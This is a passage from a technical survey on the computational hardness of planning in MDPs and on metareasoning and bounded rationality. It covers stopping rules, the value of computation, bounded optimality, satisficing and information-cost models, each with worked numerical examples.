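Most of these results appear in *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs* (Weisz, Szepesvári and György, 2021). The paper shows that planning can be hard even without exponentially many actions. With 10,000 features and 100 steps, the threshold for its hardness result is about ten actions, up to a constant factor. For a fixed number of actions, its query bound is polynomial, but the exponent is the number of actions, so the bound can still be large.

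The last two rows differ only in whether the features have to be right in states that the agent can never reach. A planner that knew which states were reachable could delete the others, and its problem would then meet the condition in the easier row. Finding out which states are reachable must therefore be the step that can take exponentially many queries.

Another useful assumption is linear Bellman completeness, which requires that if the values at the next step are a weighted sum of the features, then one step of value iteration produces another weighted sum. Value iteration can then store d weights instead of a value for every state. Earlier algorithms needed only polynomially many samples under this assumption, but they took too long to run. *Linear Bellman Completeness Suffices for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Few Actions* (Golowich and Moitra, 2024) gave the first polynomial-time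 algorithm for any constant number of actions. The algorithm works without a simulator, for an agent that learns only by acting, but its running time is exponential in the number of actions.

*End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo, 2026) gives an algorithm that avoids this exponential growth when only the rewards and the starting state are random. For each step, the algorithm finds a small set of policies whose features can be combined to give those of any other policy. Data from these policies is enough to estimate all the weights that matter. If there are too many actions to list, the algorithm also needs a way to find the best action for given weights. The case of many actions and random transitions remains open.

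A problem that needs few queries may still take a long time to solve. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers problems with a fixed number of actions, no random transitions, and features that represent both the optimal state values and the optimal action values. Polynomially many queries are enough for these problems, but the paper translates a version of 3-SAT into them, so a fast planner would also solve that logic problem quickly.

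Karimi and Tan (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability*, study the case where the features represent the values of every policy in a given set, but not of every possible policy. They show that finding a policy within 0.05 of the best in the set can be NP-hard, even with a simulator. For a different set, they derive an exponential lower bound on running time from a randomized version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The 2026 refutation disproves that version too, so this lower bound has lost its support.

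### Continuous states and the dispute over randomization

Economists often work with continuous state variables, such as savings or the wear on an engine. They usually divide each variable's range into intervals and compute a policy on the resulting grid. With ten intervals per variable, a grid over 20 variables has 10²⁰ cells.

Chee-Seng Chow and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1989 that no method can avoid this kind of growth if it has to guarantee its accuracy on every problem whose rewards and transition probabilities vary smoothly. Here a query asks for the reward or the transition density at a chosen point, and the number of queries grows as

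$$\left(\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon}\right)^{2n+m}$$

for n continuous state variables and m continuous action variables. The factor of 2 arises because the transition density depends on both the present state and the next one. With a discount factor of 0.9, an error of 0.1 and a finite list of actions, the expression is 10⁶ for one state variable and 10³⁰ for five, before constants.

In *Using Randomization to Break the Curse of Dimensionality* (1997), the economist John Rust proposed a way around this for problems with finitely many actions. The planner draws a random sample of states and runs value iteration on those alone. To estimate the expected value of the next state, it averages the values of the sampled states, giving more weight to those that are more likely under the transition density. Rust proved that for a certain class of problems, the sample needs to grow only polynomially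 with the number of variables. His method guarantees a small error only with high probability, so the result does not contradict Chow and Tsitsiklis.

Bray (2022), in *A Comment on "Using Randomization to Break the Curse of Dimensionality"*, accepts that the method works for this class but shows that the class is narrow. A random sample can miss the states that matter. Suppose each variable runs from 0 to 1 and its next value always falls within a band 0.1 wide. With ten variables, the possible next states fill only one ten-billionth of the space, so the planner would need to sample about ten billion states to expect even one relevant one.

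Rust's proof excludes such cases by assuming that the transition density never exceeds some polynomial in the number of variables. Rust described this assumption as a notational convenience, but Bray points out that the proof depends on it. It is also very restrictive. Each variable with a band 0.1 wide multiplies the density by ten, so if there are 1,000 variables and the density may not exceed 1,000², or a million, at most six variables can have such a band. In general, Bray proves that only about log d of the d variables can depend on the past in a way that matters. Each of the others must be so close to fresh random noise that replacing it with noise would hardly change the values. In *Rust's Algorithm Under a General Sampling Density* (2021), Bray shows that drawing the sample from a different distribution does not remove this limit.

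In an earlier abstract, *Randomness Does Not Break the Curse of Dimensionality*, Bray wrote that Rust's assumptions left only a "trivial class" of problems. The published comment calls the class "limited". It also proves that the method works under simpler assumptions if the planner can tolerate large errors in a tiny fraction of states. Rust's theorem still holds, but it helps little with most of the problems that make continuous planning hard. It could apply to a firm that faces 1,000 prices, each drawn afresh every day, but not to a factory with 1,000 machines if each machine's wear depends closely on its wear the day before.

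## Deciding when to stop thinking

The results so far show how much computation it takes to reach a given accuracy. An agent that uses its own resources to compute must also decide how much accuracy is worth the computation. *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman, 1991) quotes the statistician Leonard Savage on a person who has to bet money on a remote digit of π. Under standard decision theory, this person should work out the digit first, even if the work costs more than the prize. Savage asked in 1967 whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking without creating a paradox.

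In the same decade another statistician, I. J. Good, proposed including that cost. According to Schut and Wooldridge's *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents*, Good distinguished classical "type I" rationality from "type II" rationality, which maximizes expected value after allowing for the cost of deliberation. Choosing which computations to perform, and when to stop, is called metareasoning.

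### The value of a computation

Suppose an agent can choose a safe option that yields 5 or a risky one that yields 0 or 12 with equal odds. The risky option yields 6 on average, so without further thought the agent would take it. If a computation can reveal what the risky option yields, the agent can take that option when it yields 12 and the safe one when it yields 0. This raises the average payoff to (12 + 5)/2 = 8.5, a gain of 2.5. If performing the computation reduces the payoff by 1, the agent should perform it, and ends up with 7.5 on average. If it reduces the payoff by 3, the agent would average only 5.5, which is less than 6, so it should act at once.

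The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the eventual decision, before subtracting the cost. Let μᵢ be the agent's present estimate of option i, and μᵢ′ its estimate after it sees the result. If the agent will act straight afterwards, the value is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i \mu_i'\big] - \max_i \mu_i.$$

This value is never negative, because the agent can always ignore the result. It is zero if no possible result would change the choice. In the example, the value is highest, at 3, when the safe option pays 6, which makes the two options look equally good. It falls to 0.5 if the safe option pays 1 or 11, and to zero if it pays 12.

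The value of a computation also depends on options it gives no information about. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) gives an example with three options. The first pays −1.5 or 1.5 and the second pays 0.25 or 1.75, each with equal odds, while the third pays a known amount. If the third pays 0, learning what the first pays is worth 0.25 and learning what the second pays is worth nothing. If the third pays 1, learning about the first is still worth 0.25, but learning about the second is worth 0.375. The agent therefore can't decide what to think about by scoring each option separately.

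Good suggested valuing computations this way in the 1960s, to control the search of a chess program. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea into a general method around 1990. As Schut and Wooldridge describe the method, the agent always has a default action, the one that looks best at present. At each moment it either takes that action or performs a computation that might lead it to choose a different one. The world may change while it computes, so the agent compares acting now with acting later on better information. Russell and Wefald used the method to control search in the board game Othello, with encouraging results.

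### How many policies to evaluate

An agent with too many policies to list could evaluate a few at random and keep the best. Einav and Fehling (1990) study a problem of this kind in *Computationally-Optimal Real-Resource Strategies for Independent, Uninterruptible Methods*. Gas is leaking into a space station, and a computer simulates possible responses one at a time until it is better to stop and carry out the best one found.

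A simpler case has an exact answer. Suppose the values of the policies are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each evaluation costs 0.001. If the agent fixes the number of evaluations n in advance, the best of them is worth n/(n + 1) on average, so the net value is

$$\frac{n}{n+1} - 0.001\,n.$$

The 31st evaluation raises the expected best by 1/(31 × 32), or 0.00101, which is slightly more than it costs. The 32nd adds only 0.00095. The agent should therefore evaluate 31 policies, for an expected best of 0.969 and a net value of 0.938.

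The agent can do better by deciding after each evaluation whether to continue. If the best policy so far is worth b, the next one beats it with probability 1 − b, and by (1 − b)/2 on average when it does. One more evaluation is therefore worth (1 − b)²/2, which equals the cost of 0.001 when b is 1 − √0.002, or 0.955. The agent should accept the first policy worth more than that. About one policy in 22 qualifies, so the search takes about 22 evaluations on average. The accepted policy is worth 0.978 on average, and the net value is 0.955. This rule beats the fixed sample because the agent stops as soon as it finds a good enough policy and keeps searching until it does.

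| Cost per evaluation | Best fixed number | Net value of fixed number | Threshold for accepting a policy | Average evaluations with threshold | Net value with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9 | 0.810 | 0.859 | 7 | 0.859 |
| 0.001 | 31 | 0.938 | 0.955 | 22 | 0.955 |
| 0.0001 | 99 | 0.980 | 0.986 | 71 | 0.986 |
| 0.00001 | 315 | 0.994 | 0.996 | 224 | 0.996 |

The net value equals the threshold because an agent whose policy is worth exactly the threshold gains nothing, on average, by continuing. Cutting the cost of each evaluation by a factor of 100 makes ten times as many evaluations worthwhile.

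The number of policies doesn't appear in any of these formulas, so the agent needs about 22 evaluations on average whether there are 2,187 policies or 10⁶⁰. Similarly, the accuracy of an opinion poll depends on how many people the pollster asks and hardly at all on the size of the country. The number of policies would matter only if the list were short enough for the agent to reach the end, and only about one search in a hundred takes more than 100 evaluations.

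### When good policies are rare

This depends on how the values are spread. Suppose instead that one policy is worth 1 and all the others are worth 0, as in the hidden-reward tree. An agent that evaluates 31 policies out of 10⁶⁰ will almost certainly find nothing. If it searches until it finds the good policy, it has to evaluate about half of them on average. At 0.001 per evaluation, this costs less than the good policy is worth only if there are fewer than about 2,000 policies. With 1,000 policies, the agent should search until it finds the good one, for a net value of about 0.5. With 2,187, the search would cost 1.09 on average, so the agent does better to pick a policy at random, even though that policy will almost certainly be worthless.

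The three-step tiger problem is closer to this second case. An agent that listens three times gets −3 without any search. Only nine of the 2,187 policies do better, and only the best one, at 2.72, has a positive value. A random sample of 31 policies has a 12 percent chance of including at least one of the nine and a 1.4 percent chance of including the best. Dynamic programming with pruning always finds the best policy after considering 105 candidate plans.

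Random sampling therefore works well only if a reasonable share of all policies is good. On harder problems, an agent has to use the problem's structure to guide its search. It must then decide which steps of the search are worth the computation, instead of how many whole policies to evaluate.

### Thinking as a decision problem

Hay and colleagues give a formal model that covers both kinds of decision. The agent has options with unknown utilities U₁, …, U_k and a set of computations whose results carry information about them. The state is the list of results so far. In each state the agent either pays c for another computation or stops and takes the option that looks best. The problem of what to think about is thus itself an MDP. If the agent stops after N computations, with results S_N, the value of its metareasoning policy is

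$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i \mu_i(S_N) - cN\big].$$

The expected number of computations under the optimal policy satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[N] \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[\max_i U_i] - \max_i \mu_i}{c},$$

where the μᵢ are the estimates before any computation. The numerator is the value of perfect information, which is what the agent would gain by learning every utility before choosing. No amount of thinking can gain more than this, so an agent that expected to spend more would do better to act at once. In the example with the safe and risky options, the value of perfect information is 2.5. If the agent could only study the risky option through small computations at 0.1 each, it should perform no more than 25 on average.

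The bound can be far above the true number. An agent that picks one of the evenly spread policies at random gets 0.5 on average, and perfect information would raise this to nearly 1, so at 0.001 per evaluation the bound is about 500 evaluations. The best rule uses 22.

Even when the average amount of computation is limited, a single run can be very long. Suppose one option succeeds half the time, and another succeeds either a third or two-thirds of the time, with equal probability. The agent can simulate the second option with little computation. Each success cancels out one failure, so after five of each the agent knows exactly as much as it did at the start, and if simulating was worthwhile then, it still is. The next two simulations cancel out with probability 4/9, so a run can last for any length of time, although long runs are exponentially rare. An unlucky agent may use more computation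 than the decision was worth. It has still made no mistake, because at each point it could not recover the computation it had already used.

In other problems, the number of simulations has a firm limit. If the second option's success rate is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, each simulation tends to shift the estimate less than the one before. Hay and colleagues prove that the optimal policy then never runs more than 1/(4c) − 3 simulations, where c is the cost of each simulation. If c is 0.001, the limit is 247.

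### Looking one computation ahead

Finding the optimal metareasoning policy can take much more work than the decision is worth. The simplest shortcut is to assume the agent must act after at most one more computation, and to stop if no single computation is worth doing. This one-step rule is optimal for the evenly spread policies because the best value found so far never falls, so an evaluation that isn't worth doing now will never become worth doing later. Hay and colleagues prove more generally that the agent should stop if the one-step rule would stop it now and in every state that further computation could lead to.

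They also prove that the rule never continues when it should stop, so it can only err by stopping too early. This happens because it often takes several results to change an agent's mind. Suppose the safe option pays 3, the risky one still pays 0 or 12, and each computation gives a hint that is right 70 percent of the time. After one bad hint, the risky option is still worth 3.6 on average, so the agent would take it anyway. A single hint is therefore worth nothing, and the one-step rule stops immediately. But after two bad hints, the risky option is worth only 1.86, and the agent should switch. Getting one hint, and a second if the first is bad, raises the average payoff by 0.33 before costs and takes 1.5 hints on average, so it is worthwhile if each hint costs less than 0.22.

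The one-step rule also fails when the agent is searching for a single good policy. With 1,500 policies, one evaluation improves the agent's chance of ending up with the good one by 1/1,500, or 0.00067, which is less than the evaluation's cost of 0.001. An agent following the rule therefore never starts searching, although searching until it found the good policy would have an expected net value of 0.25.

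Hay and colleagues propose a less short-sighted rule called "blinkered". For each option, the agent considers any number of further computations about that option, assuming it will learn nothing more about the others. In tests with 25 options, the blinkered rule did better than every other rule they tried. The one-step rule stopped improving as the penalty for each computation fell, because the agent soon reached a point where no single result could change its choice.

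Hay and colleagues tested related ideas on Go programs, which choose a move by simulating many games. A common method called UCT picks the next simulation with a rule designed for slot machines, where every trial pays or loses real money. In Go, only the move the program finally plays affects the real game, so the slot-machine rule explores weak-looking moves too little. It also has no way to decide when to stop. Hay and colleagues modified a strong program, Pachi, to choose which first move to simulate using a bound on the value of information, and to save unused simulations for later turns. On a 9 by 9 board with 10,000 simulations per move, their version beat the UCT version in 64 percent of games. The advantage was greatest with an intermediate number of simulations. With very few, stopping early led to bad moves, and with very many, the saved simulations added little.

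### Dividing time between problems

Many agents face a deadline instead of a penalty for each computation. In the late 1980s, Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy developed a method for this case, based on what they called anytime algorithms. The agent can interrupt such an algorithm at any time and get an answer, and the answers improve with more time. In policy iteration, for example, the agent can stop after any round and use the current policy. An algorithm's performance profile gives the expected quality of its answer after each amount of time.

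With a profile for every problem, the agent can schedule its thinking. Schut and Wooldridge describe the procedure, which works backward from the last deadline. Suppose one decision is due in three minutes and another in five. Successive minutes of thought add 5, 3 and 1 to the value of the first decision, and 6, 4, 2 and 1 to the value of the second. Only the second decision can use the last two minutes, which add 10 to its value. The procedure then gives the first three minutes to the largest remaining gains, which are 5 and 3 from the first decision and 2 from the second, for a total of 20. An agent that worked forward, always choosing the larger immediate gain, would use two of the first three minutes on the second decision and gain 18 in total.

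Boddy and Dean proved that the backward procedure is optimal if each problem has diminishing returns, meaning that each minute of thought adds no more than the one before. They applied it to a robot courier that must choose the order of its deliveries and the path between them. The problem becomes harder when one system combines several anytime algorithms. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys ways of controlling such systems.

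### Choosing computations can itself be hard

Metareasoning can replace one hard problem with another, as Conitzer and Sandholm proved for three basic settings in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*.

Dividing computing time between problems is hard when returns do not always diminish. For example, a newspaper company might have until 5 a.m. to improve the routes of its delivery trucks in three cities. With five hours of computing, the best plan is to spend three hours on one city and two on another, for a saving of 2.5. With six hours, the best plan is to spend them all on the third city, for a saving of 4. The company can't build the six-hour plan by adding an hour to the five-hour one. Finding the best division is NP-complete even if the company can predict every saving perfectly.

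This result causes difficulty only when the number of time steps is enormous. If time comes in N equal steps, dynamic programming finds the best way to divide them among m problems in about mN² operations. With diminishing returns, as in Boddy and Dean's theorem, even an enormous number of steps poses no difficulty.

The other two settings are hard because the agent doesn't know the results of its computations in advance. In one, a robot can dig at one of three sites, which may hold gold, silver and copper respectively, or not dig. Gold is worth 5 and has a probability of 1/8. Silver is worth 3 and copper 2, each with a probability of 1/2. An empty hole is worth 0, and not digging is worth 1. Testing for silver takes three units of time, and each of the other tests takes two. With five units, the robot should test for silver first. If it finds silver, copper no longer matters, so it should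 test for gold. Otherwise, it should test for copper. This plan has an expected value of about 2.28, compared with 1.5 for digging at the silver site without any tests. Choosing the first test is NP-hard in general, even if a single test reveals an option's value and the only possible values are −1, 0 and 1.

In the last setting, the agent has to work out which state it is in. A robot reaches a gap in the floor that is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Descending a staircase is worth 2 and jumping a hole is worth 1, but a wrong guess destroys the robot, so it must be certain before it tries either. With time for one test, it should check whether it is inside a building, which can prove that the gap is a staircase. With time for two different tests, it should start by dropping a small object and listening for it to land. That test can never identify the gap by itself, but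 the robot can use the result to choose the second test. This plan has an expected value of 5/12, whereas any plan that starts with another test has an expected value of at most 1/3. The general problem is PSPACE-hard, so metareasoning can be as hard as planning in a short-horizon POMDP.

Conitzer and Sandholm's results apply to perfect metareasoning in the worst case. Rules that are approximate or usually fast are still possible, so they do not regard the results as an argument against metareasoning. Einav and Fehling's problem, for instance, is also NP-complete, but they solve it by dynamic programming in time polynomial in the magnitude of the numbers involved. Their method assumes that the result of one simulation carries no information about the next. This assumption fails when policies share parts, as they do in most planning problems.

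### The cost of deciding how to decide

The other main objection is that metareasoning also takes computation. If the agent should consider how much computation it uses to think about a decision, it should presumably also consider how much it uses to decide how long to think, and then how much it uses to decide that, without end. Mongin discusses this regress in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?* among possible reasons to doubt that optimizing is always rational.

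Lipman shows that the regress does not make the idea of an optimal decision procedure inconsistent. Suppose someone can take either $100 or a bet that pays nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 otherwise. The best choice is already determined, but the person doesn't know what it is, so a model of this person has to include other options, such as testing the number on a computer. The person may be unsure how long the test would take, so the model also needs ways of finding out, such as buying a book of algorithms. Each new option brings new uncertainty, so the model needs further options to deal with it.

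Lipman asks whether this process ever reaches a complete set of options, one that already includes every way of reducing the uncertainty about its own members. Infinitely many rounds may not be enough, because a procedure that uses one computation from the first round, another from the second and so on would belong to none of them. Lipman therefore continues the process beyond the first infinity, using set theory's ordinal numbers to count the further rounds. If there is a limit on how much information one computation can use, the process always reaches a complete set, and the person then chooses the option that looks best.

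The theorem helps the economist who models the agent more than the agent itself. It proves that a complete set exists without showing how to construct it. It also takes as given the agent's first impressions, which may be so wrong that the option that looks best is a poor one.

Thorstad's *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* reviews two other ways philosophers have tried to stop the regress. One is to weaken the standards of rationality so that the agent doesn't have to optimize at every level. The other is to judge an action by the deliberation that led to it. On the second view, an agent that accepts a policy worth 0.96 after a sensible search has acted rationally, even though better policies exist.

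Economists who model the cost of thinking usually include the cost of solving the original problem but ignore the cost of deciding how long to work on it. The policy-sampling example shows why this can be reasonable. If the agent uses a threshold of 0.93 or 0.97 instead of 0.955, it loses less than 0.005, the cost of five evaluations. It should therefore spend no more than that on finding a better threshold, and even less on deciding whether to look for one. A rough guess about when to stop is often good enough because the agent loses very little from small errors near the best stopping point.

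A large error can make an agent choose the wrong method altogether, as when it assumes an even spread of values but only one policy in a billion is any good. Correcting that mistake may be worth as much as the original decision, so the agent has to decide how much computation to devote to metareasoning. In *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, Horvitz and Breese (1990) treat this as a problem of dividing limited resources between planning the computation and carrying it out.

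### Rules learned in advance

An agent that faces many similar decisions can work out a stopping rule once and reuse it. Finding the threshold of 0.955 takes a few lines of algebra, but applying it takes only one comparison per policy. In more complicated cases, a program can learn the rule from practice problems before it has to act, which spreads the computation used for learning over every later decision.

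Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2018) tested a learned rule for choosing computations on three kinds of problem: deciding when to stop, dividing computation between competing options, and planning a sequence of actions. The rule came close to optimal on all three and compared well with earlier approximations. In an emergency-management scenario, it was still useful when they counted the time spent on metareasoning, which is the test relevant to the regress objection.

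How well a learned rule works depends on how well the practice problems represent the real ones. Someone also has to choose the learning method, so the work of choosing shifts from the agent to its designer, who can do it before any deadline applies. Under bounded optimality, the designer chooses the agent's whole program this way, looking for the best one that a given machine can run.

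## Other accounts of rational choice under limited computation

### The best program for a given machine

A chess program that always finds the best move may take 10⁵⁰ times too long to find it, so in a real game it would lose on time. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, conclude that a theory of rational agents should rank programs instead of moves, because the program is what a designer controls. Let M be a machine, L_M the set of programs it can run, and **E** a set of environments with a probability for each. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program

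$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in L_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E}),$$

where V is the expected value of running program l on M. This value includes whatever the agent loses by acting late. The best program need not plan at all, as long as no other program that fits the machine does better on average.

This definition stops the regress of deciding how to decide because it scores only complete programs. A program may reason about its own reasoning, but the time this takes lowers its score like any other delay. It does not have to prove that its deliberation was the best possible for a particular decision.

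Russell and Subramanian's main example is a machine that reads postcodes and sorts letters into bins. Letters arrive at random intervals. When a new letter arrives, the machine must sort the current one using the best reading it has, or reject it if it has none. The designer can choose from 40 neural networks, and the slower ones read more accurately. The program is a list of networks to run in order.

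A smaller case from the same paper shows the trade-off. Three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first ten seconds. The slowest procedure has a 30 percent chance of finishing before the deadline, so running it alone is worth 0.21 on average. Running the five-second procedure alone is worth 0.25. Running the two-second procedure first provides a fallback but delays the better answer, and these effects cancel out, so the sequence is also worth 0.25. If the quickest procedure took one second instead of two, the sequence would be worth 0.30 and would be the best program. When the deadline is known, it is always enough to run the best single procedure that finishes in time.

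In the simulated mail sorter, the best sequence earned about 7 percent more than the best single network on the same hardware when letters arrived at the most productive rate. Its advantage grew when the intervals between letters varied more.

The designer still has a lot to compute. For the mail sorter, this includes the speed and accuracy of every network and the distribution of arrival times. Dynamic programming then finds the best sequence of n procedures in about n²L steps, where L is their total running time. But John Binder showed that if the designer can only query an arbitrary deadline distribution one point at a time, any method needs exponentially many queries in the worst case. Enumerating less restricted programs is hopeless. Russell and Subramanian don't name the best chess program for a computer with eight megabytes of memory, which can hold 2 to the power 2²⁶ different programs,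 a number with about 20 million digits.

Designers therefore usually improve one part of a program at a time. Farquhar (2004) did this for planners that solve sliding-tile puzzles and find routes on grids, in *Incremental Search Algorithms for On-Line Planning*. Better ways of choosing a move from the search results gave the largest gains, while better rules for directing and stopping the search helped less. The parts also had to work well together.

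Russell and Subramanian offer a weaker standard that doesn't depend on the details of the machine. A program l is asymptotically bounded optimal if some constant k exists such that

$$V^*(l, kM, n) \ge V^*(l', M, n)$$

for every rival program l′ and every complexity n above some minimum. Here kM is a machine k times faster than M, and V* is the worst result over environments of complexity n. The program may thus waste a constant factor of computing power, just as complexity theory ignores constant factors in running time.

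Under this standard, one program can serve for every deadline. It runs the best program for a deadline of one second, then the best for two seconds, four, eight and so on, and keeps the best answer so far. A machine four times faster makes up for the time spent on the extra runs, because for any deadline t, the first time limit in the series that is at least t is less than 2t, and all the limits up to and including that one add up to less than 4t. In the mail-sorting simulation, this program on the faster machine beat the specially optimized sequences at every arrival rate.

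The regress stops only because the definition doesn't count the time the designer spends computing. If it did, the designer would have to decide how long to look for a better program, and the regress would resume.

### Accepting what is good enough

Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist, proposed a less demanding approach in the 1950s. He argued that people and firms have neither the information nor the computing power to compare all their options, and that they usually come across options one at a time. They can instead take the first option whose outcome is satisfactory, which Simon called satisficing. In a 1955 article, he described a house seller who sets a minimum price each day, takes the best offer above it, and sets a new minimum if none arrives.

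The acceptance level, which Simon called the aspiration level, comes from experience. It rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. Without this adjustment, an agent that accepts only policies worth at least 0.955 will search forever if no policy is worth more than 0.5. If it lowers its level a little after every failure, it will eventually stop, whatever the policies are worth.

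The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that simple rules can give better results than optimization, as well as taking less work. An optimizer works from estimates, and the option with the highest estimate is often one whose value it has overestimated. Suppose an agent's present policy is worth 5 and it considers 100 alternatives, each really worth 4. If its estimates of the alternatives have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking one will appear to be worth about 6.5. The agent will almost always switch and lose 1. The rule "keep what works" avoids this loss without any computation. However, if one alternative were really worth 8, the optimizer would usually find it and the simple rule would miss it.

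One of Gigerenzer's examples from practice is the rule of dividing savings equally among the available investments. In 2009, Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared this rule with 14 optimizing methods on seven sets of financial data, and none consistently did better. The optimizing methods had to estimate average returns and how the returns moved together, and errors in these estimates cancelled out the theoretical gains from optimizing.

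Defenders of optimization reply that a simple rule is optimal once the analyst accounts for the relevant uncertainties and the losses from computation. In the example with 100 alternatives, an optimizer that knew how unreliable its estimates were would discount them and keep its policy. The stopping rule for evenly spread values in the previous section makes an acceptance level of 0.9 exactly optimal if each evaluation reduces the payoff by 0.005, and a level of 0.8 if the reduction is 0.02.

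This reply has little content unless someone measures the cost independently, because an analyst can find a cost to justify almost any behaviour. Halpern and Pass (2014) acknowledge in *Algorithmic Rationality* that their own theory has this problem, since a high enough cost of switching can explain the use of any computable strategy. Ortega and colleagues likewise note that for any policy one can construct an objective that it maximizes. The reply also assumes that the agent or its designer knows how large the model's errors are, whereas Gigerenzer's argument applies to situations where nobody knows this.

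### Charging for information

Ortega and colleagues take a middle position, in which the agent accepts policies at random but is more likely to accept better ones. The agent starts with a prior probability Q(π) for each policy π, which reflects habit or earlier knowledge, and deliberation changes these priors into new probabilities P(π).

To put a price on this change, Ortega and colleagues think of deliberation as a search for a target by random sampling. If a fraction p of the samples hits the target, the search takes 1/p samples on average. They assume that the cost depends only on p, that smaller targets cost more, and that costs add up when the agent narrows the search in stages. For example, finding a tenth of the options and then a tenth of those must cost as much as finding a hundredth directly. Only a logarithm meets these conditions, so the cost is −(1/β) ln p for some positive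 number β. Applied to a change from Q to P, the same reasoning leads to the objective

$$\sum_\pi P(\pi) V(\pi) - \frac{1}{\beta} \sum_\pi P(\pi) \ln \frac{P(\pi)}{Q(\pi)}.$$

The first sum is the expected value of the chosen policy. The second measures how far the agent has moved from its prior, in units of information, and 1/β is the penalty per unit.

At the optimum, moving a little probability from one policy to another must not change the objective. The quantity V(π) − (1/β) ln(P(π)/Q(π)) must therefore be the same for every policy. Solving for P gives

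$$P(\pi) = \frac{Q(\pi)\, e^{\beta V(\pi)}}{\sum_{\pi'} Q(\pi')\, e^{\beta V(\pi')}}.$$

Each policy's weight is its prior probability times exp(β × value). The agent keeps its prior when β is zero and approaches a perfect optimizer as β grows.

Suppose an agent has a habit worth 1 and two less familiar policies worth 2 and 3. At β = 1, the weights are 0.7e = 1.90, 0.2e² = 1.48 and 0.1e³ = 2.01. Dividing each by their sum, 5.39, gives the probabilities.

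| | Value | Prior | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | 1 | 0.700 | 0.353 | 0.016 |
| Second policy | 2 | 0.200 | 0.274 | 0.089 |
| Third policy | 3 | 0.100 | 0.373 | 0.895 |
| Average value | | 1.40 | 2.02 | 2.88 |
| Information cost | | 0 | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| Net value | | 1.40 | 1.68 | 2.27 |

The agent can choose policies with exactly these probabilities without calculating them. It draws a policy from its prior, evaluates it, and accepts it with probability exp(β(V − V_max)), where V_max is the highest possible value. If it rejects the policy, it draws again. In the example, this takes 3.7 draws on average at β = 1 and 9 at β = 3. Since the example has only three policies, it would be easier to evaluate them all.

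The procedure makes more sense for long lists. Ortega and colleagues simulated it with a million policies, all with the same prior probability. They squared evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1 and randomly assigned the results to the policies as their values. The number of evaluations grew roughly in proportion to β, while each further increase in effort improved the value by less. Integrating over this distribution of values gives about 19 evaluations and an average value of 0.89 at β = 10, and about 199 evaluations and 0.99 at β = 100. As with a fixed acceptance level, the number of policies doesn't matter if the distribution of values stays the same.

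Information probably doesn't measure how much computation an agent really uses. If we measure computation by the number of evaluations, the random rule doesn't make the best use of them. In the simulated problem, an agent that accepts a policy exactly when it is worth at least 0.897 also makes 19 evaluations on average, but it gets 0.95 instead of the random rule's 0.89.

An example from Halpern and Pass shows a larger mismatch. A safe has a combination of 40 binary digits. Learning the first 20 digits reduces the number of combinations to try from about 1.1 trillion to about a million. Learning the other 20 then saves only the remaining million tries. Each half contains 20 bits of information, so a cost proportional to information is the same for both, though learning the first half saves about a million times more work. A logarithmic cost could fit the time a search takes on a machine with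 unlimited parallel processors, but not the energy it uses. Ortega and colleagues say that the exact relationship between their information costs and computing time or memory is unknown.

### One search under different rules

The table compares the accounts on the policy-sampling problem from the previous section, where each evaluation subtracts 0.001 from the net value. In the first case, values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as the agent expects. In the second, they reach only 0.5, but the agent still expects them to reach 1. The information rule's net value in the first case is highest at β = 31.6.

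| Rule | Average evaluations, values up to 1 | Net value | Average evaluations, values up to 0.5 | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept at 0.955 or more | 22 | 0.955 | never stops | unlimited loss |
| Start at 0.955, lower the level by 0.01 after each failure | 9.5 | 0.925 | 55 | 0.402 |
| Accept at 0.478 or more | 1.9 | 0.737 | 22 | 0.467 |
| Information rule, β = 31.6, V_max = 1 | 32 | 0.937 | 116 million | about −116,000 |

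Simon's kind of revision yields 0.03 less than the fixed level of 0.955 if the values do reach 1, but it protects an agent that is wrong about the highest possible value. Under the information rule, an agent that overestimates that value rejects almost everything.

Under bounded optimality, the designer chooses the program that does best across the expected environments. This adds no new rule to the table. If the two cases are equally likely, the falling level averages 0.66 and the best fixed level, 0.478, averages 0.60, so the designer should prefer the satisficing program with a falling level. A program that identified which case it was in could do better, but no program could average more than 0.71.

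Gigerenzer disagrees with Russell and Subramanian mainly about what the designer can know. Russell and Subramanian's approach requires a probability for each environment. Without these probabilities, the designer has no average to maximize and cannot show that lowering the level by 0.01 is better than lowering it by 0.02. Gigerenzer would reply that a rule with a good record in similar situations is safer than the optimum of a model that may be wrong.

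### Work budgets and reusable results

A program that is best at one computation budget may be poor at another. For example, one chess engine may play better than a second when both have little computation, but the second may gain more from a larger budget. Sunehag, a researcher at Google DeepMind, therefore compares systems across all work budgets in *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), while holding fixed the outside information they receive. Sunehag calls the performance a system can reach at each budget its "grasp", and success that takes a great deal of work despite low grasp "grind". One system's grasp dominates another's if it can reach every level of performance the other can, using no more work than the other needs.

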